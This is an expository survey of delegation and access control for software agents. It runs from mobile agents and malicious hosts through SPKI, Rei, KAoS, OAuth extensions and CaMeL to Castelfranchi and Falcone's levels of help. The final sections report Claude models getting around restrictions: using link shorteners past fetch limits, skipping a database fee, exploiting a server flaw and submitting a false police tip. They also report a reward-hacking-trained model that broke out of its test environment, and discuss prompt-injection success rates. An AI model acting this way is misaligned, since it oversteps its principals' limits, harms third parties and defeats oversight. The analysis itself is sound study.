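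Barak and colleagues extended the argument to signatures by constructing a secure scheme, also artificial, whose signing program nobody can obfuscate. The result rules out a tool that works for every program, but leaves open whether someone can hide a particular useful one, or hide it for ten minutes as Hohl wanted. It also leaves room for weaker guarantees such as indistinguishability obfuscation. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this from well-studied assumptions, although it remained far too slow for a shopping agent. Even a perfect obfuscator would not prevent a host from lying about its competitors' fares or running the agent twice.

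Secure hardware later provided a partial answer. In 1998, Gray and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that every host would have tamper-resistant equipment in the near future. From 2015, Intel sold processors with enclaves, protected areas whose contents the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An enclave can prove to a remote user which program it is running. But the user has to trust the chip's maker, researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves several times, and the host still controls what information reaches the program.

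### Why mobile agents declined

In September 2000 a group of mobile-agent researchers discussed the future of their field over dinner in Zurich. Kotz, Gray and Rus (2002), in *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research*, report that the group saw no "killer app" and doubted that anyone would find one. The group considered the malicious host problem largely unsolved, but thought many applications didn't need a solution, because a university or telephone company could run mobile agents on a closed network where it controlled every machine. They advised researchers to stop building complete mobile-agent systems and instead offer code mobility as a component that programmers could add where it helped.

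By 2004 the tone was harsher. Vigna, in *Mobile Agents*, a two-page paper from that year, gave ten reasons for the failure. Four concern security:

- Hosts cannot easily authenticate and control agents, because an agent has a developer, a signer, a sender and a previous host, and it is unclear whose identity should count.
- A malicious host can "brainwash" an agent by changing its code or memory, and others will then blame the agent's principal or developer for what it does.
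- An agent cannot keep a secret that it has to use on someone else's machine.
- Mobile agents resemble worms, and a network built to carry them would carry worms as well.

Vigna's other six reasons are more ordinary. He found that mobile agents performed poorly, were difficult to design, develop and test, and lacked both a widely installed platform and a shared language for dealing with the programs they met. Although Vigna had invented execution traces, he now called brainwashing extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to detect and prevent.

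Johansen, in *Mobile Agents*, a paper from the same conference, put much of the blame on the researchers. They had built more than 100 systems, most of which added little, while leaving hard problems such as security and fault tolerance unsolved. The field's main conference had already held its last meeting in 2002, after its organisers saw submissions fall in number and quality.

*Is Code Still Moving Around?*, a 2007 retrospective by Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, found that mobile agents had virtually no real-world use, while simpler forms of mobile code had done much better. Code on demand, in which a user's computer downloads a program and runs it, had come into everyday use through JavaScript on web pages. Remote evaluation, in which a user sends code to a server and gets back a result, survived in database queries and printing.

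This pattern fits a security explanation quite well. A browser that runs JavaScript needs protection from the code, and researchers had solved that half of the problem. A database query visits only one server and carries no signing key. Carzaniga and colleagues say that security was arguably the primary reason mobile agents failed. But elsewhere in the paper they name complexity as the key factor, and they admit they cannot tell whether the lack of reliable systems caused the lack of applications or resulted from it.

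Performance was also a serious problem. An agent that visits ten sites and collects 50 kilobytes at each carries 50 kilobytes away from the first site, 100 from the second and so on, up to 500 from the tenth. That adds up to 2,750 kilobytes, plus the agent's own code each time, whereas an ordinary program at home would download 500 kilobytes. The agent could avoid most of this traffic by keeping only the cheapest offer, but the principal would then have no record of the other offers to check for tampering.

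Lack of demand was probably the main reason mobile agents were not widely adopted. If malicious hosts had been the main obstacle, the agents should have done well on closed networks, where everyone trusted the machines. Network management was a promising case, since an agent looking for the busiest connection needs to carry only one figure from machine to machine. Even there, established products and commercial interests kept them out. On the open Internet, search engines removed much of the need for agents that roamed for information, and better connections made it easier to stay online. After reviewing dozens of ways for an agent to pay on an untrusted host, Claessens and colleagues questioned whether it needed to, since the user could often make the final payment from home.

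### From brainwashing to prompt injection

Language-model agents mostly do not move between hosts. The model usually runs on computers that its provider controls, and the agent fetches pages from elsewhere. An airline whose pages it fetches cannot read its memory, so in effect the agent's builders have followed the old advice to use only trusted hosts. The principal still has to trust the provider, which has the same power over the agent as any other host would.

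But prompt injection can redirect the agent, much as Vigna's malicious host could. If a hidden sentence on C's website made the agent ignore the other two fares, the booking would still come from the principal's account. In August 2025 Anthropic reported tests of such attacks on a version of Claude that could operate a web browser. Across 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without added defences and 11.2% with them. That November, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a different test, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. Even at 1%, an agent that met 100 independent attacks would have a 63% chance of falling for at least one.

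A malicious web page differs from a malicious host in ways that both help and hurt the principal. A host completely controlled a visiting agent, including any safety check the agent carried, whereas a web page can only supply text, which the model often doesn't follow. Software outside the model can hold the payment key and refuse an order for £2,000 whatever the model has read. Rules like those in Borselius and colleagues' certificate are therefore easier to enforce for an agent that doesn't move to other computers.

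A brainwashing attack, however, required control of a computer that the agent visited, whereas an attacker using prompt injection may need only to post a hotel review or send an email. Older detection methods don't help much because they look for altered code or impossible data. A successful prompt injection leaves the model's code intact and adds text to a context that is supposed to change with every page. Prompt injection is closer to the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into misusing its own authority. Some newer defences track where each piece of data came from.

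The design with a master agent and helpers may carry over better. A model with no power to buy could read the airlines' pages and pass on only a flight number and a fare in a fixed format. A separate program could then compare the fares and pay. C could still lie about its price, but a hidden sentence on its page could not reach the program that holds the key.

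## SPKI, Rei and KAoS: passing authority along a chain

The confused deputy problem, which prompt injection resembles, first appeared on computers that many people shared. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive the debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. To save them, it had permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The compiler overwrote the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

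The operating system correctly identified the compiler as the program making the request, and the compiler had the right to write there. Checking the customer's identity instead would have protected the billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from saving its statistics, since customers had no right to write to the statistics file either. The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added an instruction for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's last written version of the rules for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

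Hardy's solution was the capability token, an unforgeable piece of data that lets its holder perform a stated action. ("Capability" here does not mean an AI system's abilities.) The compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and the customer would hand the compiler another for the debugging output. A customer without a token for the billing file could not pass one on, and typing the file's name would not grant access to it.

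On a single computer, the operating system can stop programs from forging tokens, but a chain of agents on different computers with different owners needs another way to prevent forgery.

### SPKI certificates

SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) protected permissions with digital signatures. Ellison and five co-authors set out the design in *SPKI Certificate Theory* (1999) and acknowledged a large debt to capability systems, including Hardy's.

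Most certificates of the time tied a public key to a name. A computer that received one learned who held the key, then had to look up what that person could do. An SPKI certificate ties a permission directly to a key, so the computer has one issuer to trust instead of two and can't confuse two people with similar names. Someone who copies the certificate gains nothing without the matching private key. It has five parts:

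- The issuer is the key of whoever grants the permission.
- The subject is normally the key of whoever receives it.
- The delegation flag, true or false, determines whether the subject may pass the permission on.
- The authorisation is the permission itself, such as reading one directory or spending up to a certain sum.
- The validity dates are its start and end.

Ellison's example is a firewall in front of US military computers. If the firewall worked from a list of names, the list would be huge, and the Army and the Navy would each need the right to edit part of it. With certificates, the firewall stores a single entry that lets the Secretary of Defense delegate access. The Secretary certifies subordinates, who certify their own, until someone at the bottom receives permission to use one protocol but not to pass that permission on.

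### Combining two certificates

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $200 until 31 December and delegate further. The agent grants a helper $500 until 15 January, with no right to delegate. The helper presents both certificates to a payment service:

⟨user, agent, true, up to $200, until 31 December⟩

⟨agent, helper, false, up to $500, until 15 January⟩

The service checks the signatures. It can combine the certificates because the first allows delegation and its subject, the agent, is the issuer of the second. It takes the issuer from the first certificate, the subject and the flag from the second, and only as much money and time as both allow:

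⟨user, helper, false, up to $200, until 31 December⟩

In general, ⟨I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁⟩ and ⟨I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂⟩ yield ⟨I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂⟩, provided that S₁ = I₂, D₁ is true and both intersections succeed. The service intersects the dates by taking the later start and the earlier end. If the agent had made the helper's certificate valid only from 2 January, the dates would not have overlapped and the helper could not have spent anything.

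The agent could have written $5 million in the second certificate without changing the result. Longer chains are combined the same way, two certificates at a time, so the tenth helper can never have more authority than the user gave the first agent. This attenuation follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on any agent behaving well.

But the arithmetic doesn't track total spending. If the agent certifies ten helpers for $200 each, together they can spend $2,000. One helper could also spend $200 several times. To prevent this, the payment service has to record every purchase made under the user's original grant. Telescript's permits handled this better because an agent had to share its own allowance with its helpers, but that worked only if every machine enforced the permits correctly.

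### Why the flag is only true or false

The SPKI group disagreed about how much control an issuer should have over further delegation. One camp wanted issuers to have no control, because a keyholder who may not pass on a permission can still lend out the private key or sign requests for someone else. A ban might therefore only encourage careless handling of keys. Others replied that people value their keys too much to lend them, but this is less reassuring when the keyholder is a program.

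Another camp wanted a numeric limit on how far a permission could be passed, such as "two further steps", which was the original design. The group dropped it because nobody could predict the right number. A keyholder might need one more step to create a temporary key for a laptop. A depth limit also does little to contain a permission, since it doesn't restrict how many keys each holder certifies. With a limit of two steps, an agent could certify 100 helpers and each helper another 100, or 10,100 keys in total.

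The group chose the flag because issuers sometimes need to forbid delegation. For example, the US Commerce Department might let a manufacturer declare its own encryption software exportable because the two have a legal agreement. It would not want the manufacturer to pass that right to a company that had not signed such an agreement.

### Rei: delegation with conditions

An SPKI certificate grants a permission, but it can't forbid or require an action, and agent researchers wanted to do both. *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment* (Kagal, Finin and Joshi, 2003) presented Rei, a language for places where people with handheld devices come and go and nobody can list all the users in advance. A Rei policy can contain rights, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release someone from an obligation. One of the paper's examples requires a company's employees to display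 their badges at work.

In another, John gives Mark the right to use the lab printer:

delegateSpeechAct(john, mark, right(printLabPrinter, (project(john, SomeProject), project(mark, SomeProject))))

"SomeProject" is a variable, so the condition holds whenever the software can find a project on which both of them work. If Mark moves to another project, he loses the right without anyone revoking it. John can also revoke it at any time. Rei has a second kind of delegation, whose condition has to hold only at the moment of delegating, so the rights that an employee hands out remain valid after the employee leaves the company.

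Rei also lets someone delegate a right without being able to use it. For example, a manager could let staff use an expensive printer without being allowed to use it herself. Ellison's group had considered this separation and found it pointless, since the manager could create a second key for herself and grant it the permission. Rei forbids people to delegate to themselves and can set conditions on who receives a right. This makes the separation more sensible in Rei, as long as the software can identify people.

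Kagal and her colleagues tried out part of the language in Vigil, a prototype that controlled access to office services such as printers. Vigil made each delegated permission expire after a very short time and then rechecked the chain, so if one person in the chain lost a right, everyone further down soon lost it too.

### KAoS: enforcement outside the agent

The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida developed KAoS with funding from NASA and DARPA, the US military's research agency. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* (2003), by Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, gives an example policy that forbids members of a group of agents called Arabello-HQ from sending unencrypted messages to anyone outside the group.

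KAoS places a small program called an enforcer between the agent and the outside world. When an Arabello-HQ agent tries to send a message, the enforcer intercepts it, compares its sender, destination and encryption status with the policies in force, and lets it through or blocks it. If the enforcer cannot determine whether the message is encrypted, it applies the prohibition. A faulty agent can't skip the check, because the check is not part of the agent's code.

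Obligations were harder to enforce than prohibitions, because an enforcer can block a forbidden message but can't make an agent send a required one. If a policy required a status report every five minutes, KAoS would have to watch for the report and, if none came, try to fix the problem or reduce the agent's permissions. In 2003 KAoS could represent obligations and find conflicts between them, but not yet enforce them.

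KAoS's most original feature was a method for repairing conflicts between policies. Suppose a second policy, with lower priority, allows all agents to send weather reports to anyone. This conflicts with the first policy whenever an Arabello-HQ agent sends an unencrypted report to an outsider. KAoS would replace the second policy with narrower ones that still allow everything except those reports: agents outside the group may send any report to anyone, members may send encrypted reports to anyone, and members may send unencrypted reports to one another.

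The developers were trying KAoS in several research programmes. CoAX, the Coalition Operations Experiment, used agents to model a military coalition whose members had different rules. UltraLog worked on keeping military logistics software running under attack. NASA wanted policies for a softball-sized robot that would fly inside a spacecraft and work with astronauts. In *KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services* (2004), Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues added three more applications, including one in coalition search and rescue.

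In test results from 2003, KAoS found and repaired conflicts in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer of the time. Loading each new policy into its reasoning software typically took about ten times longer. These speeds suggest that the method was practical for small sets of policies, but the tests didn't measure whether the policies stopped agents from doing damage.

### What held adoption back

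None of the three systems came into wide use. SPKI remained an experimental standard, and Rei and KAoS stayed mostly within research projects. Their designers' accounts suggest three difficulties, though it is hard to say how much each mattered.

Policies took a lot of work to write. Kagal and her colleagues thought describing a comprehensive policy might be "time consuming, if at all possible", and they hoped people could keep policies simple and delegate the rest. The one-sentence Arabello-HQ rule takes about forty lines of markup. KAoS had a graphical editor to hide the markup, but somebody still had to define each kind of action before it could appear in the editor, and a programmer had to write an enforcer for it.

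In large organisations, many people also write policies, and the policies conflict. KAoS settled conflicts by comparing priority numbers and dates, while Rei let its users rank policies or decide that prohibitions override permissions. Such rules always produce a decision, but it may surprise the people who wrote the policies. For example, an administrator who raises one priority number can change what agents may do under a policy somebody else wrote.

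Revocation was awkward because a signed certificate stays valid wherever copies of it go. The issuer can publish lists of cancelled certificates, but an attacker can keep a cancelled certificate in use by blocking delivery of a new list. SPKI therefore required a current list for any certificate that depended on one, and a new list could not take effect until the old one expired. If the lists ran from Monday to Monday and an agent went wrong on Tuesday, it would keep its authority for six more days. SPKI also offered a fresh online check for every use, but this required the issuer's computer to be available each time.

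There was probably also too little demand, since few people before 2010 had an agent that spent their money. OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard with a much smaller aim, did succeed. It lets a user give one online service limited access to an account at another without sharing a password. For example, a user can let a calendar read flight bookings from an airline. The airline writes a short list of permissions and the user approves some of them. There is usually only one step of delegation and nothing for the permissions to conflict with. The airline can cancel access in its own records.

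### Scoped authority for language-model agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, its companion for logging in, to language-model agents. One token identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and lists any known limitations it has. The user signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets the delegation's scope and expiry date. A website can then check that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent represents and what it may do. Much of this is close to SPKI, except that the website receives information about the agent as well as its key.

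The newer part is that users would write policies in ordinary language. South and colleagues list KAoS among the older languages that computers can enforce reliably, but find such languages lengthy, tied to particular systems and poorly suited to open-ended tasks. Under their proposal, the user writes something like "the agent may edit the projectAlpha folders but not the financial ones", a language model turns this into formal rules, and the user reviews them. That could remove much of the labour that Rei and KAoS required. It also creates a new risk that the model misses a folder of invoices with an unhelpful name and the user doesn't notice. South and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave testing the translation to future work.

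One proposal is that when an agent passes work to another, the second agent interprets the first one's limits in its own system and sends back a structured version for approval. This is more flexible than intersecting two SPKI certificates, since the agents don't need a shared vocabulary. It is also less certain, because a limit like "only what the project needs" is much more open to interpretation than "up to $200".

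Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that an OAuth token's contents are fixed once a service issues it, and that a chain of agents would need several tokens nested inside one another. They treat delegation as a contract whose terms the system evaluates at each request. For example, an employee might let an agent read her mail only while the agent operates inside the company's network. Rei had conditions of this kind in 2003, and the rule that scope must narrow along a chain is older. Ibrahim and Li add a way to lay these rules over a company's existing permissions without rewriting them. They support it with proofs and with measurements of the extra computing time on large artificial sets of permissions, but this evidence doesn't show how well it would control working agents.

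*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey by Zhou and Zhang, includes other proposals of this kind. One, CAPMAS, uses macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add restrictions that later holders cannot remove. This gives the same attenuation as SPKI. CAPMAS differs from SPKI at the start of the chain, where software chooses the initial scope by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions. If the software chooses too broad a scope, the cryptography still enforces that scope. VERA, another proposal, covers agents that receive authority from more than one source. If two agents have each authorised the same helper and the user cancels one of them, the helper keeps its access through the other.

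### Signed purchase mandates

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. A user who is present signs a mandate for an exact basket of goods and its price. A user who wants the agent to buy later, such as when tickets go on sale, signs a mandate with conditions such as a maximum price. As *Provable Authority* (2026) explains, the protocol uses a hash to tie a mandate to the contents of a transaction, so changing the basket invalidates the signature.

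The idea of putting the purchase conditions in a signed statement goes back to the undetachable signatures of the mobile-agent years. The protocol's contribution is mostly practical. It gives shops, card companies and agent makers a common format, plus receipts that they can examine in a dispute. (Whether such a purchase binds the user is a question for contract law.)

A signature alone does not stop an agent or an attacker from presenting the same mandate twice. According to *Provable Authority*, Lan and colleagues later added a check that allows each mandate to be used only once, even when several requests arrive together. *Provable Authority* proposes its own protocol that also limits total spending. Before an agent can pay, the system reserves the amount against both a limit for each purchase and a limit for all purchases combined. In the SPKI example, the first helper to reserve $200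 would leave nothing for the other nine.

### CaMeL: limits that follow the data

None of these tokens protects a language model quite as Hardy's would have protected the compiler. A programmer would have decided in advance which token the compiler used for which file, whereas a language-model agent decides as it reads, and some of what it reads may come from an attacker. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, therefore treat prompt injection as a kind of confused deputy, in which untrusted text gets the agent to act with the user's authority.

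*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that restores the separation. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name, but it can't use any tools. A hidden instruction in the notes therefore can't add a step to the program.

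It could still trick the second model into returning the attacker's address. So the software that runs the program labels every piece of data with its source and who may see it, and keeps those labels on the data through each step. Before sending the document, the software checks whether the owner of that address may see it. If not, it blocks the message or asks the user.

Computer scientists have worked on tracking the flow of information since the 1970s, and the strict separation of authorities comes from Hardy. CaMeL is new in building both around a language model that cannot reliably keep authorities separate itself. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, it completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system, which is a small loss for blocking a whole class of attacks. But somebody still has to write the rules about who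 may see what, as with KAoS, and frequent requests for approval may teach users to click "yes" without reading.

### Misuse within the scope

The main objection to all this work is that an agent with the correct scope can still misuse it, as Telescript's pizza-ordering agent could. A user can narrow the scope to one concert, two named seats and an exact price, but by then the user has done most of the work of buying the tickets. An agent may also do harm by combining actions that are harmless separately. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it, but an agent that may read the customer list and write to suppliers can send them the list.

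More detailed checks can deal with some of this. CaMeL's labels could stop the customer list from going to a supplier. *Bounded Agents* describes a system that records what an agent has done in a session and blocks forbidden combinations of actions, though someone has to anticipate those combinations first. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the security principles are well established. The main gaps they found were in enforcing limits at the moment an agent acts and in limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions.

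The second gap looks manageable for money. If every payment goes through one record, a $200 total limit caps the loss at $200, even when the agent is malicious or an attacker controls it. It is much harder to limit the total information an agent reveals. Thirty permitted questions about average pay in different groups of staff might together reveal one person's salary, and it is difficult to know in advance which question will make that possible. A single permitted email can also do damage that a refund can't repair.

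## Castelfranchi and Falcone: what exactly is delegated

A certificate can record which action an agent may take, but not why the principal wants it. Suppose a woman in London has a noon meeting in York and tells an agent, "Book me the 9:00 train." If the 9:00 is running late, the agent can't tell from its permission to buy a ticket whether she would accept the 8:30. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council in Rome, tried in the late 1990s to define exactly what one party hands to another in a request like this. They described it in terms of what each party believes, wants and intends.

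### When an agent may drop a goal

A BDI agent sticks to its intentions, so its designer has to decide when it may drop one. From 1991 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, working in Melbourne, turned Bratman's theory of intention into a formal logic and into working programs, including one for sequencing aircraft landings that they tried out at Sydney airport. They described three strategies for keeping or dropping an intention:

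- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. If the railway cancels the 9:00, this agent goes on trying to book it.
- A single-minded agent also gives up once it no longer believes that success is possible.
- An open-minded agent keeps the intention only while it still has the goal behind it, so it can also stop because the woman's meeting has moved online.

In their 1999 workshop paper *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi say that an agent "adopts" a goal when it has the goal because its principal does, and only for as long as its principal does. This is close to open-minded commitment. The agent therefore has to find out when its principal changes her mind, and she may well forget to tell it.

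Checking also takes time. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff tested agents that scored points by reaching holes on a simulated grid before the holes disappeared. "Bold" agents finished a plan before reconsidering it, while "cautious" ones reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

### A task is an action and a result

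Falcone and Castelfranchi define a task as a pair, τ = (α, *g*), in which α is an action and *g* is the result it should bring about. Anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action, though they may not know which. In the train example, α is buying a ticket for the 9:00, but *g* could be either that the woman has a ticket or that she is in York by noon, and it isn't clear from her sentence which she means. A designer can learn from the definition that the agent needs to know *g*, but not how the agent should work it out.

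In closed delegation, the principal specifies the whole task and the agent carries it out. In open delegation, the principal states a result ("get me to York by noon") and leaves the method to the agent. A principal can also leave a condition open, as in "book a train if the roads look bad", where the agent decides what counts as bad.

Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that open delegation is usually necessary, not just convenient, because the principal lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge that the task needs. The woman cannot know tonight which trains will have seats in the morning. But the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the more likely it is to do something its principal didn't expect.

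### Relying on someone and asking them

Suppose the woman's colleague always books seats for the whole team, and she counts on that. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. She includes the colleague's action in her plan, but she hasn't asked for it, and the colleague may not know she is relying on it. Strict delegation requires an agreement. Both sides then know that she wants the result, that the other party can achieve it and has committed to doing so, and that she won't do it herself.

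In *Delegation and mental states* (2007), Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, including Castelfranchi, put a similar distinction into logic. They first repaired a well-known definition of intention that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had published in 1990. In that definition, a persistent goal is one that an agent keeps until it has achieved the goal or believes it to be impossible. A persistent goal is an intention if, in every future the agent prefers, one of the agent's own actions comes before the goal is achieved. But the action need not cause the result, so the definition implies that someone who plans to visit a shoe shop on Saturday and persistently wants a sunny weekend intends the sunshine.

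Lorini and colleagues add a belief about dependence:

Intᵢ φ = AGoalᵢ φ ∧ Belᵢ ¬Stit₍others₎ Fφ

Here *i* is the agent, φ is the result, "Stit" is short for "sees to it that", and F means "eventually". AGoalᵢ φ means that *i* wants φ and does not believe that φ already holds. The second part means that *i* believes the others' present choices do not guarantee that φ will eventually hold. Nobody can intend sunshine under this definition, because sunshine doesn't depend on what anyone does.

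In passive delegation, *i* wants *j* to bring about φ and thinks *j* might do so without prompting. In active delegation, *i* believes that *j* will not act without prompting, and does not assume that φ will come about without *j*. Lorini and colleagues prove that *i* intends *j* to bring about φ in active delegation but has no such intention in passive delegation. This matches ordinary judgement fairly well. If the colleague forgets the tickets one week, the woman is merely unlucky, but she has grounds for complaint if an agent accepted her request and forgot.

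### Who checks the outcome

Delegating a task does not settle who checks that it was done. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities: the agent can check its own work, a third party can check it, the principal can check it herself, or nobody does. An agent that reports "booked" is checking its own work. If the railway emails the ticket directly to the woman, she can check the booking herself in seconds.

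Castelfranchi and Falcone tie this choice to trust. A principal has different degrees of trust in an agent's separate abilities, such as planning, persisting and judging whether it has succeeded. She might let it choose the train but still want to check the ticket. An agent has more autonomy when the principal specifies the task less fully, does less of the checking or leaves more decisions to it, and these can vary independently.

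### Five levels of help

An agent that accepts a task still has to decide how closely to keep to it. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help. With the request for the 9:00 train, and a noon meeting in York that the agent knows about, they look like this:

- Literal help: the agent buys a ticket for the 9:00 and does nothing else.
- Over-help: it buys that ticket and also a return for the evening, which she had not mentioned. Her plan stays the same, but the agent adds to it.
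- Critical help: it sees that engineering work will delay the 9:00 until 12:20, so it buys a ticket for the 8:30, which arrives at 10:50. She gets the result she wanted by a different action.
- Critical over-help: it buys the 8:30 ticket and the return as well.
- Hyper-critical help: it notices that she has forgotten a hospital appointment that morning, so it buys no ticket and asks the York office for another date. She gets neither the train nor the meeting, because the agent has put an interest she had overlooked above her request.

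At every level above literal help, the agent does something other than what its principal asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi think most of the resulting conflicts are resolved quickly, because the agent intends to help and its principal has usually "entitled" it to show some initiative, meaning both know the principal won't object.

When she does object, they trace the objection to one of three causes. The change may upset the rest of the plan, for instance if a colleague was going to join her on the 9:00 at Peterborough. She may disagree with the agent about the facts, perhaps because she knows that the engineers finished early. Or the agent may have had no right to make the change, even if it was a good one, because only her company's travel desk is allowed to change bookings.

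The levels measure how far an agent departs from a request, not how much harm a mistake would do. Buying her an unwanted return for £90 with no refund is over-help, while moving her to an earlier train at the same price is critical help. She would probably mind the wasted £90 more, so it would be odd for a designer to allow over-help and ban critical help.

### Whether responsibility passes with the task

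Timothy Norman and Chris Reed, in several papers from 2000 onwards, modelled delegation and responsibility together. They treated delegating as giving an order, drawing on the philosopher Charles Hamblin's work on imperatives. An order can call for an action ("buy the ticket") or for a state of affairs ("see to it that I have a ticket"), and the two kinds of order put different demands on whoever accepts them.

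Suppose the woman's agent passes the purchase to a helper. If she ordered the agent to see to it that she has a ticket, it may use a helper to do so. The helper is then responsible for buying the ticket, but the agent has not fulfilled its own order until she has one. On this reading, delegation adds a responsible party to the chain without releasing the previous one. If she ordered the agent itself to buy the ticket, passing the purchase on does not comply with her order.

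Norman and Reed also took up Hamblin's distinction between satisfying an order in fact and satisfying it "whole-heartedly". If a colleague happens to buy the woman a ticket, her order is satisfied in fact, even if her agent ignored it. The agent satisfies the order whole-heartedly only if it keeps to a course of action that leads to the ticket. The difference matters the next time she needs a ticket, because an agent that was merely lucky will probably fail to get her one.

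An account like this helps trace an error to a particular step in a chain. It is less useful to a principal who wants compensation, because a program has no money or reputation of its own to lose.

### Why nobody could check a belief

Definitions based on beliefs and intentions have a practical weakness, and the sharpest dispute about it concerned the languages agents used to exchange messages. KQML, the first widely used one, came out of a US research programme in the early 1990s, and FIPA's standard followed it. Both languages defined message labels by the sender's mental state. Under FIPA's definition, a railway's agent may "inform" the woman's agent that the 9:00 has seats only if it believes this, does not believe that the woman's agent already has a view on the matter, and intends the woman's agent to believe that there are seats.

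In 1998 Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge each pointed out that an outsider cannot test this. To show that the railway's agent broke the rule, someone would have to show what it believed. Wooldridge observed that nobody knew how to determine what an arbitrary program believes, and that checking could be impractical even for programs with a clear logical structure. The railway is also unlikely to hand over its code. Singh added that the definitions assumed sincere agents, a poor assumption for a marketplace where agents belong to competing firms.

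Singh's alternative was to define messages by the public commitments they create. Suppose the railway's agent offers a seat on the 9:00 for £42 if payment arrives by 18:00. In a notation that became common later, the message creates

C(railway, traveller, payment of £42 by 18:00, seat on the 9:00)

in which the railway owes the traveller the seat once the condition holds. If she pays at 17:40, the railway has an unconditional duty to provide the seat. If the records show a payment and no seat, the railway has broken its commitment, and nobody needs to know what its agent was thinking. A message that informs can work the same way, by committing its sender to the truth of the statement.

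This reply is good for settling disputes, but you can't tell from a broken commitment whether the railway's agent lied, made a mistake or was working from old data. Those explanations call for different remedies and lead to different predictions about the next booking.

The same criticism applies to the levels of help. An agent that moves the woman to the 8:30 because it believes the 9:00 will be late is giving critical help. If it moves her because the operator of the 8:30 pays its maker a commission, it isn't helping her at all, yet the purchase record is the same. The owner of a BDI program could at least read its stored beliefs. A language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts, but that text may not show what drove the decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company tries not to train on this written reasoning, because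 that might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The company nevertheless found that it had accidentally trained on it in a fraction of its training runs.

### Claude's workarounds in 2026

Real actions by language-model agents are harder to classify than train bookings. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described actions Claude had taken on real websites and servers during tests and work inside the company. Mostly, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It reached data protected by a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted sensitive forms that it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access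 in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) points out that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so an outsider cannot tell how common this behaviour is.

The link-shortening case fits the older theory well. If Claude was trying to get a page someone had asked for, it pursued the right result by a method its principal had closed off. In that case, it gave critical help without entitlement, which provokes the third kind of objection, that the agent had no right to make the change.

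In one of the other cases, Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. This also looks like critical help, because it reached the same result by a different route. But the agency, not Claude's principal, had set the restriction, and the principal might have been happy to get the data for free. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's model, all three grounds for objecting belong to the principal. The model doesn't account for outsiders whose permission also matters, and a principal can't authorize an agent to skip someone else's fee.

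*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information on one of them. The delegation was extremely open, because the model had to choose the task as well as the method. Sending a tip is arguably a task that people perform on that page, so this might count as literal help. Much of the fault then lies in the delegation, although a sensible human assistant would have known not to submit the form. Anderson also reports another incident, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before that step. That resembles over-help, but only if the model believed that someone wanted it to submit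 them.

Over-help depends on such a belief about the principal. Falcone and Castelfranchi explicitly exclude agents with goals of their own, and a trained model might have acquired some. Anthropic's August post concerned earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic attributed them partly to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task, and suspected that flawed training environments had contributed. In an experiment, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn rewards. The model was strongly motivated to score highly, and in simulations it broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The publicly available models they ran through the same simulations did not misbehave as much.

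A model that pursues a high score will usually do what its principal wants, because that is how it gets the score. But a shortcut can let it score well without doing what its principal wants. An agent that takes the shortcut does so without considering what its principal would want, so this is not a case of helping too much.

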